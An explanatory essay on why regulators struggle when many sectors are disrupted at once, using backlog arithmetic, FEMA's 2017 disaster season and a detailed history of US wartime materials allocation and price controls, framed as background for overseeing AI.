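# How regulators cope when many sectors are disrupted at once, and what that means for AI oversight

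## Why simultaneous shocks are harder than the same shocks in sequence

Regulators write and enforce the rules for an industry or a kind of risk. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines may be sold, and other agencies supervise banks, power companies or factory safety. Most regulators handle a fairly steady flow of applications, inspections and complaints. Occasionally a new technology or a crisis adds to that flow, and the regulator usually has some room to absorb the extra work before the next surge.

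Several shocks sometimes come at once, as they did in the Second World War, the oil crises of the 1970s, the aftermath of the 2008 financial crash and the COVID-19 pandemic. Artificial intelligence (AI) may have the same effect, because it is entering medicine, finance, schooling and office work within the same few years. Most of the evidence is American because American agencies left the fullest records of the earlier episodes. Regulators elsewhere answer to different courts and legislatures and may fare better or worse.

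### What a regulator has to work with

Regulatory capacity is what a regulator can do with its staff, expertise, legal powers, information and leaders' attention. Scholars of public administration define it differently. Martin Lodge and Kai Wegrich, in risk&regulation's *Advancing governance innovation* (2014), limit the term to monitoring, inspecting and enforcing. They treat it as one of four capacities that every policy needs, along with analysis, coordination between bodies that share authority, and front-line delivery. Lodge and Mennicken (2017), in *Capacity in regulation*, apply the term to all four, and say these depend on money, technical skill, staff numbers and access to information. ANZSOG's *Rethinking policy capacity, competencies and capabilities* (2019), a summary from the Australia and New Zealand School of Government, reports considerable disagreement over the wider idea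 of "policy capacity", to which some scholars add political skill.

The broad sense of capacity is more useful for studying shocks, because a shock can exhaust one kind of capacity and leave the others unused. An agency may have plenty of inspectors but nobody who understands the new product. Lodge and Wegrich give the example of the 2008 crisis, when regulators and banks both knew little about the new financial products. Attention should also count as a kind of capacity, because a new kind of problem usually needs a decision from the agency's leaders, whose time is limited. Lodge and Mennicken mention attention only as a barrier to building capacity.

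### One agency with many demands, or many agencies with one cause

Shocks are simultaneous when new demands reach one or more regulators before they have dealt with the earlier ones, and sequential when regulators have time to deal with each shock before the next begins.

Simultaneous shocks take two forms. In one, a single agency faces several new demands at once, perhaps unrelated. For example, a medicines regulator might have to deal with an epidemic, a new class of drug and a factory scandal at the same time. In the other, a common cause (a single event or technology) creates demands in many sectors at once.

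How regulation is divided among agencies affects how easily it can handle a new technology. *Regulatory Capacity* (2026), a George Washington University study, compares gene therapies with connected and autonomous vehicles. In the United States, gene therapies all go through the FDA, and they fitted its existing route for experimental drugs fairly easily. Responsibility for self-driving vehicles is split among a federal vehicle-safety agency, a separate federal agency for trucks and buses, state driver-licensing offices, highway patrols and road departments. Those bodies had divided the work on the assumption that the driver and the vehicle are separate. General-purpose AI has a wider reach still. Xavier (2026) points out in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* that the same system can be used in many sectors, which makes it harder to settle who is responsible for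 it.

An overloaded agency can borrow help from other agencies, but when the same shock hits them too, they may have none to spare.

### A worked example

Suppose an agency can decide 100 cases a month and normally receives 60. Four shocks will each add 60 cases a month for three months.

Suppose one shock hits alone, with 120 cases arriving each month and the agency deciding 100. The backlog (cases received but not yet decided) grows by 20 a month and reaches 60 when the shock ends after three months. Arrivals then fall back to 60 a month, so the agency can decide 40 more cases a month than it receives, and it clears the backlog in a month and a half. If it takes cases in order, the longest wait is 0.6 months, for an applicant who joins when the backlog is 60. Total delay can be measured in case-months, where one case-month is one case waiting for one month. The backlog rises steadily from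 zero to 60 and falls steadily back to zero over 4.5 months, so the total delay is half of 60 times 4.5, or 135 case-months.

If the shocks come six months apart, the agency goes through this four times. If they coincide, each month 300 cases arrive and the backlog grows by 200.

| | Four shocks, six months apart | Four shocks at once |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cases | 720 | 720 |
| Highest backlog | 60 | 600 |
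| Time to clear it once the shock ends | 1.5 months | 15 months |
| Longest wait | 0.6 months | 6 months |
| Total delay | 540 case-months | 5,400 case-months |

Simultaneous shocks create the same amount of extra work as separate ones but ten times the delay, because an agency can't save unused capacity for later. When the shocks come at different times, the agency uses its 40 spare decisions a month to catch up between them. When they coincide, it has only the same 40 to handle 240 extra cases, and then needs more than a year without new shocks to catch up.

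Let *s* be the agency's spare monthly capacity, *a* the extra monthly cases from each shock, *n* the number of shocks and *T* their length in months. When the shocks coincide, the backlog peaks at (*na* − *s*)*T*, and the total delay is *T*² × *na* × (*na* − *s*) / 2*s*. This is (*na* − *s*) / (*a* − *s*) times the delay from the same shocks in sequence, which gives the factor of ten (200 / 20). The ratio is largest when each shock alone only slightly exceeds the agency's spare capacity. If each shock added only 40 cases a month, the agency would build no backlog when the shocks came in sequence, but would have 360 undecided cases by the end of the shocks if they coincided.

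Whether shocks count as simultaneous also depends on the agency's capacity. Each shock in the example occupies the agency for 4.5 months, so a six-month gap lets it finish with the first before the second arrives. If it loses 15 percent of its staff and can decide only 85 cases a month, the same shock occupies it for 7.2 months, and the second arrives while it is still dealing with the first.

Instead of taking cases in order, leaders can practise triage, which means choosing openly which work to do first, which to delay and which to drop. If they put the emergency first and the shocks come in sequence, ordinary work slows to two-thirds of its usual pace for three months. If all four shocks come at once, ordinary work stops for more than seven months and 432 ordinary cases pile up. These cases are displaced work, meaning ordinary duties left undone because staff have moved to the emergency.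 Triage changes which cases wait, but the total delay is still 5,400 case-months. It may be well worth doing if the emergency cases matter more.

The example overstates how well the agency would cope by assuming that tired staff decide as quickly and as well as rested ones, and that a case is no harder to settle after six months than on the first day. It also assumes that every case needs its own decision, which has the opposite effect.

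### Why lending staff works until everyone needs it

The four shocks could instead hit four agencies, each of which can decide 100 cases a month and normally receives 60. When a shock hits one agency alone, that agency falls short by 20 decisions a month. The other three together have spare capacity for 120 decisions a month, so a modest loan of staff covers the gap and no backlog forms.

Lending staff between agencies works if the shocks are independent, meaning that a bad month at one agency doesn't make a bad month at the others more likely. If a common cause hits all four agencies in the same month, 480 cases arrive and the agencies can decide only 400 between them. Every agency is short of staff, so none has anyone to lend. Transferring cases between agencies doesn't reduce the joint backlog, which still reaches 240.

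Pooling staff saves less when the agencies' demands are correlated. If *n* agencies pool their staff, the reserve that each must hold against bad months is multiplied by √((1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*), where ρ is the correlation between their demands, from 0 if they vary independently to 1 if they rise and fall together. With four agencies and independent demands, each needs half the reserve it would need alone. At a correlation of 0.5 each needs 79 percent, and at 1 pooling saves nothing. Adding more agencies does not help much, since at a correlation of 0.5 each agency in even a very large pool still needs about 71 percent.

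Hospital ventilators in the spring of 2020 are a well-studied case of pooling. Mehrotra, Rahimian and colleagues (2020), in *A Model of Supply-Chain Decisions for Resource Sharing*, modelled American states passing machines to one another through a central agency, which could help because their epidemics would peak on different dates. In a similar model, *From predictions to prescriptions* (2020), states could largely meet their needs with help from their neighbours. Both papers calculate what states could have done. In the first model, a state gives up idle machines only above a safety stock set in proportion to its own expected demand. Lenders that expect the same shock will therefore stop lending before it arrives.

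In 2017, Hurricanes Harvey, Irma and Maria struck the United States within a few weeks, and wildfires in California followed. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) responds to disasters and writes few rules, but it had to move a limited staff between emergencies, as a regulator would. *2017 Hurricanes and Wildfires* (2018), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the overlap forced FEMA to move staff from other disasters to Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands. At the peak in October, 54 percent of deployed staff were in roles for which they did not hold FEMA's "Qualified" title. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Report Says Lack of Staff, Resources, Planning Hurt FEMA’s 2017 Disaster* (2018) reports that help was slow to reach the fires because most of the workforce was already on hurricane duty. It also reports that FEMA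 was about a third short of staff before the first storm, so the overlap does not fully explain these problems.

Federal agencies did, however, lend each other staff on a large scale. FEMA gave other agencies more than 1,000 assignments in the two territories, and the Army Corps of Engineers installed over 1,700 emergency generators in Puerto Rico, compared with 310 after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Most federal departments had people to send because a hurricane adds little to their ordinary work. But borrowed staff are not interchangeable. When GAO later held focus groups with more than 100 staff from the 2017 and 2018 disaster seasons, participants described colleagues who were qualified on paper but lacked the skills or experience for the job.

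### The offices that every agency shares

One of the 2017 shortages was of debris-removal contractors, and money could not fix it quickly. Too many places needed debris cleared at once, and clearing debris is the first step in recovery. The contractors were a shared bottleneck, meaning a person, office, skill or budget that many agencies depend on and that limits them all together.

Regulators in different sectors depend on the same institutions and people. They need the legislature for new powers, the head of government to settle disputes between departments, and the courts to decide suits from firms that dislike a decision. A new technology may have only a few hundred specialists, whom every agency wants to hire in the same year, in competition with industry. Lodge and Mennicken doubt that strong regulation can exist at all where firms can undermine any decision by appealing directly to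 politicians or fighting for years in court. In quiet times such appeals are a nuisance to one agency, but in a common shock, appeals from every sector reach the same politicians and courts at once.

Having many agencies does not prevent delays when they all depend on the same legislature. If the legislature takes two months to pass each emergency statute and handles them one at a time, a single agency that needs new powers waits two months. If four agencies need them at once, the last waits eight months, however hard its staff work. Splitting that agency into ten smaller ones would only lengthen the queue.

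Herbert Simon, the American economist and political scientist who studied how people decide with limited time and knowledge, gave a general explanation based on the scarcity of attention. Information is plentiful in modern organisations, but it uses up the attention of the people who receive it, creating what he called "a poverty of attention" (quoted in Jonaityte and Warglien, *Attention and organizations*). Organisations get round this limit by dividing labour, so that each unit can work on its own task and ignore the rest, and many tasks go on in parallel. But they tend to deal with conflicting goals one at a time.

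Jones and Baumgartner (2005) applied this to American government in *The Politics of Attention*. The Postal Service and the Energy Department can work at the same time without the president's attention, and old decisions run for decades this way without anyone at the top reconsidering them. Matters that are controversial or cut across departments go up to leaders, who can take only a few at a time, in series. Congress sends bills to committees to spread the load, but a serious bill still needs debate in the full chamber, and even routine votes use up the chamber's time.

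Delegation lets leaders handle more issues at once, but only up to a point, because they must check what the delegates do. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) describe the same division of work in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*. Separate groups of specialists work on thousands of issues at once, while Congress and the president take up the prominent ones one or a few at a time.

This has three consequences for simultaneous shocks. The most direct is crowding, where a warning strong enough to prompt action in a quiet month may prompt none in a busy one. Second, Jones and Baumgartner argue that emotion strongly influences the order in which leaders take up problems. They note that more Americans died on the roads in the month after the attacks of September 11, 2001 than in the attacks themselves, yet almost nobody would have moved money from one problem to the other. Third, a neglected problem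 can grow. While leaders deal with taxes, public health may deteriorate until it needs a large repair. The worked example assumes that old cases are no harder than new ones, so it probably understates the harm from waiting.

Much of Jones and Baumgartner's evidence comes from budgets. If governments adjusted programmes in proportion to many separate signals, yearly changes in spending should follow a normal curve. *A Model of Choice for Public Policy* (Jones and Baumgartner 2005) shows that changes in US federal budget categories from 1947 to 2003 did not. Very many changes were tiny, a few were enormous, and fewer fell in between than a normal curve would produce. This is what one would expect if leaders ignored most programmes most of the time and then overcorrected. Other researchers have found similar patterns in Danish local budgets and Texas school districts. But the procedural obstacles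 to passing a law would produce some of the same pattern, and budgets do not show how fast a regulator decides. The theory gives good reason to expect a queue at the top, but it does not predict how long the queue will be.

*Political Limits to the Processing of Policy Problems* (May, Jochim and Pump, 2013) describes two ways governments can react to an overload at the top. In the 2008 financial crisis, congressional banking committees could not handle every part of the problem in time, so decision-making shifted to the Treasury secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. This was fast, but Congress largely gave up its oversight at the height of the crisis. After the 2001 attacks, committees each worked on their own idea of the terrorist threat with little connection between them. They did not have to wait for a single office, but their work did not fit together.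 According to the paper, when institutions pass a problem along a chain, one opponent with a veto at any point can hold up every later step.

### What a crisis brings with it

A good counterargument is that a shared crisis, unlike an ordinary shock, brings money, legal authority and a public willing to accept unusual measures. Four separate problems may each be too small to get a bill through Congress, but one emergency that contains all four may get it through in a week. In Jones and Baumgartner's own theory, major change almost always needs attention from the top, so a crisis that captures that attention is an opportunity.

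Past cases give this some support. In the late 1960s, press coverage of crime, public worry about it and congressional hearings on it rose together. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972, as Baumgartner and colleagues recount. After the 2017 disasters, Congress had approved more than $120 billion by June 2018, and FEMA used new authority to give Texas up to $1 billion to run its own housing programme.

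Extra staff help less the later they arrive. If the agency with 600 undecided cases doubled its staff in response to the crisis, and the new people were trained and at their desks on the first day, total delay would fall by 86 percent. If they arrived after six months, it would fall by 38 percent. That gap is the case for surge capacity, meaning people, money and powers arranged in advance so that an agency can use them quickly when demand jumps. In Texas, where this was done afterwards, state officials struggled to staff a kind of housing programme that nobody had tried before. A crisis also doesn't increase the number of debris contractors or gene-therapy specialists in the short run.

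A second advantage of a common cause, which I think is worth more than the money, is that the cases it creates are often alike. An agency that normally rules on each firm or product separately can instead make a class decision, one rule or exemption that settles many similar cases together. It may also find a control point, an input or actor on which many activities depend, so that regulating it reaches all of them. In the example, one class decision could in principle settle all 720 extra cases.

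Some firms will then ask for exceptions, saying the rule does not fit them, and the agency must handle each request as a case. If one firm in six asks, 40 requests arrive a month, which exactly fills the agency's spare capacity without creating a backlog. If half ask, 120 arrive a month and the agency ends the three months with 240 waiting. So a general rule helps an overloaded regulator only if most firms can accept it, and a hastily written rule is likely to draw more requests than a carefully written one.

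### Five questions for each episode

Arithmetic can show why overlapping shocks should hurt, but not how much they did hurt or whether emergency money and powers made up for it. Answering those questions requires looking at what happened to particular agencies. Asking the same five questions about each agency makes it possible to compare a wartime price office with a drug regulator in a pandemic.

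1. How long was it before the new rules worked? The date of the law is a poor guide. What counts is when firms could get an answer and most of them were complying.
2. Where did the queue form? It may be at the agency's own desks, or further up, in the courts, the legislature or the office of one overworked official. Hiring more examiners helps only with the first kind.
3. What work did the emergency displace? Agencies count emergency decisions with some pride and seldom count the inspections they skipped, so the evidence often turns up years later in an audit.
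4. What errors followed? Haste can let bad products and false claims through, and delay can keep good ones out. Both belong in the account, though the second sort is much harder to see.
5. How did the emergency controls end? Some lapse on a date fixed in advance, some collapse when public consent runs out, and some stay for decades. Controls that stay keep hold of staff whom the next shock will need.

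## Controlling materials and prices in the Second World War, 1940 to 1946

The Second World War disrupted many sectors at once. Within about three years the US government had to find steel, copper and aluminium for ships, aircraft and ammunition, keep farms and railways supplied, and hold down prices while it spent heavily. Few existing agencies had the powers or the people for this. Gropman reports in *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* (1996) that the federal civil service grew from 940,000 when Germany invaded Poland in 1939 to 3,126,000 in mid-1943. The War Production Board, which President Franklin Roosevelt created in January 1942 to direct industry, inherited about 6,000 employees from earlier bodies and had 18,000 six months later, so about two thirds of its staff were new while it was working out its main rules.

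The board was in charge of materials and production. A separate agency, the Office of Price Administration, controlled prices and rationed goods to consumers. The Army, the Navy and the Maritime Commission, which built cargo ships, went on placing their own contracts.

### How priority ratings lost their meaning

Congress gave the government power in June 1940 to decide whose orders a manufacturer must fill first. Officials used it by rating contracts A, B or C, with ten bands in each letter, so that a firm had to finish work rated A-1 before work rated A-2. The Office of Production Management's *Report on Allocations and Priorities of War Materials* (1942), an account by the board's immediate predecessor, explains how a rating travelled:

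1. An Army or Navy officer placing a contract looked up the weapon in a directive that ranked military goods, and gave the contract the matching rating.
2. The main contractor, who needed parts and metal, usually filled in a form extending the same rating to its suppliers. The officer countersigned it to certify that the quantities were no greater than the job required.
3. The suppliers extended the rating to their own suppliers, and so on down to the steel mill or copper refinery.

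Makers of important civilian goods had to apply for a priority rating for each order. Each application went from the Priorities Division to the branch responsible for the product, often to other interested branches, then to a review section and finally to the Director of Priorities for signature. Officials handled several thousand applications a day. Construction projects worth more than $50,000 also needed approval from a committee representing seven bodies.

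The priority system broke down because an officer who marked a contract A-1 protected himself from blame if the work ran late and gave up nothing by doing so. Main contractors had the same reason to put A-1 on everything they bought. *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) describes how an A-1 rating became little more than a "hunting license" for materials, which people at the time called priorities inflation. In November 1941 officials split A-1 into ten grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j, and later they added higher ratings, up to AAA. Each new top grade restored some order until it too was overused.

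In November 1941, the month before the United States entered the war, 97.5 percent of the copper under allocation went to orders rated A-1 to A-10. The Office of Production Management calculated that if this continued through 1942, all other users would share 44,000 tons, compared with national consumption of about a million tons in 1940. Some of the A ratings were for machine tools and health supplies, so the military was not taking all of this copper, but a B or C rating was almost useless for getting any.

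Once most orders had the same rating, manufacturers filled them in the order they arrived. *Full Tide of War*, part of the official history the Bureau of the Budget published in 1946, gives the example of electrical equipment. The Navy might receive motors for ships a year from launching while an urgent Army order waited, because the Navy had ordered first.

Officials tried to reduce the casework by deciding for whole classes of users at once. More than forty industries, from locomotives to canning machinery, received a blanket rating for all the material going into their product, and one general order gave an A-10 rating to repair supplies for every manufacturer. These orders saved a lot of paperwork, but they also increased the number of ratings, which made the inflation of ratings worse.

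A second sort of class decision worked better because it reduced demand. Under a limitation order, officials capped the output of a whole civilian industry, or the metal it could use. In the last five months of 1941, large refrigerator makers could produce at 55 percent of their earlier rate, middling ones at 63 percent and small ones at 71 percent. One such order cut the use of steel, copper, aluminium and rubber together, without anyone having to rule on each. The largest case was the car industry, which had used 80 percent of the country's rubber and 34 percent of its lead. It made its last wartime car on 10 February 1942 and went on to produce about a fifth of all American war output. Small firms paid much of the price. Nelson's orders in February and May 1942 stopped the use of iron and steel in more than 400 civilian products, and Gropman describes many small businesses failing because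 they could neither get metal nor convert to war work. (Donald Nelson, the board's chairman, had been an executive at the retailer Sears.)

### One ruling for every factory

By the spring of 1942 officials agreed that they had to replace the ratings. The first replacement was the Production Requirements Plan, which the Office of Production Management had begun as a voluntary scheme late in 1941. Every three months, a factory that joined sent in one statement of all the scarce materials it needed, instead of applying order by order. The statement also listed the factory's stocks, past consumption, the ratings on its orders and what it proposed to make. Officials then decided how much of each material the factory could buy, and with what rating.

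The plan replaced many applications with one, and officials could add up the statements to learn industry's total demand for each metal. The reports revealed large excess stocks, and *Full Tide of War* credits the reports with helping production in many places.

In 1942 the board made the plan compulsory for some 10,000 of the larger war contractors, and could not keep up with the applications. Each one was now much harder to decide because the board had to weigh every factory against every other. If each contractor had listed only ten materials, officials would have had to settle 100,000 quantities each quarter, or well over 1,000 every working day. The quantities also depended on one another, since a factory with steel but no copper might be unable to make anything. Companies at every level of the supply chain applied separately, so the board had to work out how a valve maker's needs related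 to a shipyard's.

Novick, Anshen and Truppner's 1949 history of the controls, cited by Landon-Lane and Rockoff, attributes the system's failure to a staff that was too small, had too little time to get organised and met opposition inside the board. The Army also objected. Gropman notes that the armed services disliked letting civilians decide what each of their contractors received. A larger staff might therefore not have saved the system.

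### Goals beyond what the country could make

The deeper problem in both systems was that the military had ordered more than the country could produce. No method of ranking orders can fix that, for the same reason that triage left the total delay unchanged in the earlier worked example.

The board had a small Planning Committee to look ahead for such problems. The economist Robert Nathan chaired it, and another economist, Simon Kuznets, ran its research. According to the Civilian Production Administration's *Minutes of the Planning Committee of the War Production Board* (1946), the committee began work on 20 February 1942 by estimating that the United States could produce $40 billion of munitions and war construction that year and $60 billion in 1943. The plans for 1942 had come to a feasible $35 billion in December 1941, but by February larger programmes for merchant ships, warships, new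 factories and aid to allies had raised them to $47 billion. Nelson decided to try for the $47 billion.

*Full Tide of War* gives a still wider gap, with programmes totalling about $60 billion in January. The Army's own supply programme for 1942 kept changing. It was $62 billion in February, $45 billion in April and $38 billion at the end of May, then rose to $40 billion in September and fell to $31 billion in November, roughly what the Army got.

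The official history explains why the board came to think that setting production goals too high was dangerous. Weapons need matching parts, and a factory that cannot finish a tank because it lacks bearings has still used up the steel. Supply officers who feared shortages ordered early, and some tried to complete goods in 1942 that they would not ship for two years. Investigators found steel in shipyards that nobody could use for 18 months, while the Navy urgently needed escort vessels against submarines. Production ran ahead of schedule on the easy items and behind on the hard ones, and the imbalance was getting worse.

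On 6 October 1942 Nathan told the board that the 1943 programmes totalled $115 billion and were impossible. Generals and admirals defended their own shares and proposed cutting civilian goods instead. Nelson, with Roosevelt's support, asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, to revise the total. The economists were broadly right, as the board later valued the actual 1943 output of munitions, war construction and new war plant at about $80 billion. The two totals may not cover quite the same things.

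However, the generals had some reason for doubt. In 1942, industry produced 10 percent more than the committee's supposed ceiling. Gropman adds that when Roosevelt announced a peak military strength of 10.8 million, Nelson doubted that the country could equip so many, but it went on to equip over a million more than that. An estimate of capacity made in the first months of a crisis may be too low, because people are still learning the work.

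### Three metals

In September 1942 Nelson brought in Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who had been running the Army and Navy's joint munitions board. Eberstadt had several rival proposals in front of him. One committee had just come back from Britain recommending the system that the British used for steel, a group of car engineers wanted to give main contractors warrants for materials, and the armed services wanted a fixed share of each metal to distribute themselves. He shut the groups up together, with British advisers flown over for the purpose, until they had a compromise. The board announced it on 2 November as the Controlled Materials Plan. It worked in this order:

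1. Each claimant agency, meaning a department that needed metal for its programmes, estimated how much steel, copper and aluminium it would require. There were seven at first, including the War Department, the Navy and an office that spoke for civilians. By August 1943 there were fourteen, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Interrelated methods distribution materials and fabricated parts* (1943), among them the Department of Agriculture and the National Housing Agency.
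2. The board compared these estimates with the supply it expected.
3. Its Requirements Committee gave each agency an allotment of each metal for the coming quarter, and the agency had to fit its programmes to it.
4. The agency divided its allotment among its main contractors. Each share came with an allotment number, which was in effect a ration ticket showing the programme and the month.
5. The contractors kept what they needed and passed the rest on to their subcontractors, who did the same.
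6. Whoever finally bought the metal gave the number to the mill, which could then fill the order and reported its shipments to the board.

Anyone who cheated risked a $10,000 fine, a year in prison or both. Makers of parts that many industries bought, such as small motors, could not easily trace their sales to one agency, so they applied directly to the board.

Unlike a rating, an allotment was an amount of material. If the Navy gave more steel to one shipyard, it had less for another, so for the first time its officers had to choose between their own programmes. The board could also test feasibility without arguing about every weapon, because it could refuse the total tonnage and leave the Navy to decide which ships to drop.

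The Controlled Materials Plan reduced the number of decisions made in Washington. The earlier Production Requirements Plan had covered a long list of materials, including many chemicals, and the board had ruled on each factory. The new plan covered three metals, and the board ruled mainly on each agency. Landon-Lane and Rockoff call this a retreat from detailed control, although the plan is usually seen as the high point of American central planning. *Full Tide of War* describes the three metals as a rudder, because almost every weapon contained at least one of them and allocating them would therefore direct the economy. They were a control point in the sense used earlier.

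The plan was still complex. Allotments covered 13 categories of carbon steel, 10 of alloy steel and 21 classes of aluminium products. Subcontractors' lists of the metal in each product went up the chain to the agencies, and allotment numbers came back down. Novick, Anshen and Truppner called it the most complex administrative machinery of the war, and Gropman writes that it took many thousands of people. The board had moved most of the work to the agencies and contractors, who knew more about it and could do it in parallel. It had also shifted power to the military, which explains why the Army backed this plan after opposing the previous one.

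A weakness of delegation was that agencies judged their own needs. The office that allocated aluminium to aircraft makers overstated its requirements to get a bigger share. When it received less than it had asked for, it did not at first cut its plans, as it should have. Landon-Lane and Rockoff cite an account that describes this as a "double set of books", which took two quarters to reconcile.

Eberstadt's plan covered only three metals, so a shipyard might have all its steel and no valves. Charles Wilson, the president of General Electric, had joined the board in the same month as Eberstadt to schedule production, and in February 1943 the board began approving delivery schedules for scarce parts. It then added a scheme to trace parts through each chain of contractors, but dropped much of it a year later because the paperwork had become unworkable. Wilson and Eberstadt quarrelled over who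 should control the divisions that dealt with industry. Nelson settled the dispute in February 1943 by dismissing Eberstadt, whose plan had not yet started.

The Controlled Materials Plan took partial effect on 1 April 1943 and became compulsory on 1 July, eight months after it was announced and almost nineteen months after Pearl Harbor. The interval since Pearl Harbor is the relevant one for the first of the five questions. Landon-Lane and Rockoff searched Eberstadt's papers for a reason for the delay and found that the files were almost entirely about staffing. Few people had experience of controlling materials, and few of those wanted to move to Washington.

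### Did the plan come too late to matter?

Most historians have praised the plan highly. In his 1951 account, which Landon-Lane and Rockoff consider the most influential, the journalist Eliot Janeway wrote that it "flooded the fighting fronts with firepower". He cited the rise in American munitions output from about $30 billion in 1942, before the plan, to almost $60 billion in 1943. Rockoff had himself accepted this favorable view in an earlier book.

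Landon-Lane and Rockoff object that yearly totals don't show when output rose. In the board's monthly index, munitions output had already reached 86 percent of its wartime peak when the plan became compulsory. Even if the plan caused all the growth after that, it would explain a rise of only 16 percent. Kuznets's quarterly estimates, which allow for the inefficiency of new war factories, rise just 2.3 percent between the second and fourth quarters of 1943.

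They also tested each series to find when its growth changed. Growth in most series sped up in January 1942, just after Pearl Harbor, and slowed in late 1943 or early 1944. Only ammunition sped up between those dates, in February 1943, before the plan was in force.

Their third piece of evidence is that the metals were no longer very scarce. Copper output peaked in June 1943 and aluminium output in October, and both then fell because buyers ordered less. Agencies also did not use all their allotments in the last quarter of 1943, according to the board's own figures.

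| Last quarter of 1943 | Agencies requested | Expected supply | Board allotted | Agencies passed on to main contractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon steel (million short tons) | 19.6 | 15.4 | 16.7 | 15.9 |
| Copper (million pounds) | 450 | 345 | 364 | 331 |
| Aluminium (million pounds) | 803 | 782 | 728 | 686 |

Agencies left tickets unissued, so they were probably not desperate for metal. The War Production Board's *War Production in 1944* (1945) also says that shortages of materials and factories had largely ended by that year, and that the remaining shortage was of workers.

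Landon-Lane and Rockoff attribute the boom to financial incentives. They compare 1942 to the California gold rush, because the government offered profitable contracts at little risk and firms and workers rushed to take them up. Corporate profits after tax rose from $6.1 billion in 1939 to $9.0 billion in 1942 at constant prices. New factories then took time to build, and the people in them needed time to learn the work.

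The argument about timing is strong. Munitions output nearly quadrupled in 1942, while priority inflation was at its worst and the Production Requirements Plan was failing, so a good allocation system cannot have been necessary for rapid growth. An obvious reply is that firms improved in anticipation once the Controlled Materials Plan was announced. According to the paper, however, businesses had stopped believing the board's announcements by then, and the prospect of rationing would have encouraged them to hoard steel.

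Other parts of their case are weaker. In one test they compared monthly growth before and after the plan, allowing for the number of unemployed workers still available. Total munitions grew 1.2 percentage points a month faster under the plan, a difference they rightly report as statistically insignificant. But because there were so few months to compare, the margin of error runs from roughly 4 points slower to nearly 7 points faster, so the test can neither show nor rule out a useful effect.

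The unused allotments are also ambiguous, since they could mean either that metal was plentiful anyway or that rationing had stopped agencies from hoarding and padding their requests. Carbon steel, the metal in shortest supply, looks scarce in the table. Agencies asked for 27 percent more than the mills could make, and the amount they passed on still exceeded the supply.

Above all, an index of total output is a poor measure of whether factories made the right things. The plan was meant to keep production in balance, so that the hulls, engines and guns of the same ship arrived together. In dollar terms, a surplus of trucks can make up for a shortage of escort vessels, but trucks could not protect a convoy. Landon-Lane and Rockoff examine efficiency but have no direct measure of balance. They find little improvement in efficiency beyond what longer production runs would explain. Labour productivity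 in the Maritime Commission's shipyards rose by 12 percent between the time the plan became compulsory and the peak of output, which they treat as the most the plan could have contributed there.

Most likely, the plan made the later war economy more orderly but had little to do with its growth. The cut in goals that came with it may have mattered more, and did not depend on allotment numbers.

### A judge for quarrels between agencies

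Roosevelt created many agencies with overlapping duties, and their disputes often reached him. In 1941, for example, the Interior Department, the Navy, the Maritime Commission, the railway regulators and several defence bodies all had some say over oil. Roosevelt made Harold Ickes, the Interior Secretary, Petroleum Coordinator, a post in which he could advise about 20 agencies but command none. Ickes then quarrelled with the transport office over tank cars, with the War Production Board over steel for pipelines and with the price office over rationing, on which the two issued conflicting press releases. On 19 August 1942 he sent Roosevelt a draft order giving himself real authority. The Bureau of the Budget took four months to reconcile the other agencies, and the resulting order, in December, was much weaker.

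A common response to shortages was to appoint a "czar" with full power over one commodity. Rubber got one, and people proposed others for lumber, steel and electric power. *Full Tide of War* questions this approach, because a rubber czar who got all the valves he wanted left fewer for ships and for making aircraft fuel. Each czar solved one shortage but added another powerful competitor for all other supplies.

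On 27 May 1943, under pressure from a Senate committee led by Harry Truman, Roosevelt created the Office of War Mobilization. Its director, James Byrnes, was a former senator who had left the Supreme Court the previous October to run economic policy from the White House. The executive order let him settle disputes among all the agencies concerned with production, supply and transport, and required them to carry out his directives. Byrnes began with a staff of ten, while the War Production Board had about 20,000.

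Byrnes kept his office small on purpose. He ran no programmes, took his facts from the agencies' own staffs, and heard both sides of a dispute before ruling, like a judge. Agencies accepted his rulings because Roosevelt would not hear appeals. When the Navy wrote to the president to get round Byrnes, Roosevelt passed its letters to Byrnes to answer. When the Army refused to show civilians its data, Byrnes said he would take the matter to Roosevelt, and the Army gave way. Roosevelt told a friend that he at last had time to sit down and think.

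The office mattered most at the end of the war. Nelson wanted to let some factories return to civilian goods as contracts ran out, but the Army feared that workers would leave for peacetime jobs. The office allowed a limited return in August 1944, largely halted it in December when the Germans attacked in the Ardennes, and resumed it in March 1945. No agency seriously challenged those rulings. However, by the test that Landon-Lane and Rockoff apply to metals, the office also came late. Munitions production peaked six months after Byrnes took over, and the most damaging disputes, over feasibility and over who controlled the Army's contracts, had taken place in 1942. The method also depended on one trusted man whom the president listened to, and he usually heard of a problem only after it had become a dispute.

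### Freezing every price at once

Prices rise when goods are scarce and workers have money to spend. An agency that tried to set a fair price for each product would have faced far more cases than the War Production Board did. Congress gave the Office of Price Administration firm legal powers in January 1942, and for three months the agency set ceilings for particular goods. On 28 April it issued the General Maximum Price Regulation, which barred each seller from charging more than its own highest price in March 1942.

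This was a class decision, with one rule covering most of the goods in the country. Every shop could work out its own price ceilings from its records, without applying or waiting. Officials knew that the March prices were not fair or efficient in every case, but the prices were known and could be enforced quickly, which mattered more in April 1942.

Problems with the price freeze soon appeared. Shops that had been slow to raise their prices were left with no margin because their suppliers' ceilings were too high. New products had no March price, so manufacturers could avoid a ceiling by changing a product slightly. Clothing makers could keep the price and use cheaper cloth. Two shops in one street might have different legal prices for the same tin of peas, so customers could not tell which was cheating. The law also restricted ceilings on farm products, which left much of the food supply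 outside the freeze. Consumer prices rose by about 8 percent in the year after the freeze began.

Officials spent much of the war replacing the single freeze with several hundred narrower regulations. Some set a price in dollars and cents for each grade of a product, and others let sellers charge their costs plus a fixed margin. In many towns the office published lists of grocery price ceilings that shoppers could take to the counter. Each new regulation was still a class decision, but it took months of work with the trade concerned, which the freeze had given officials time to do.

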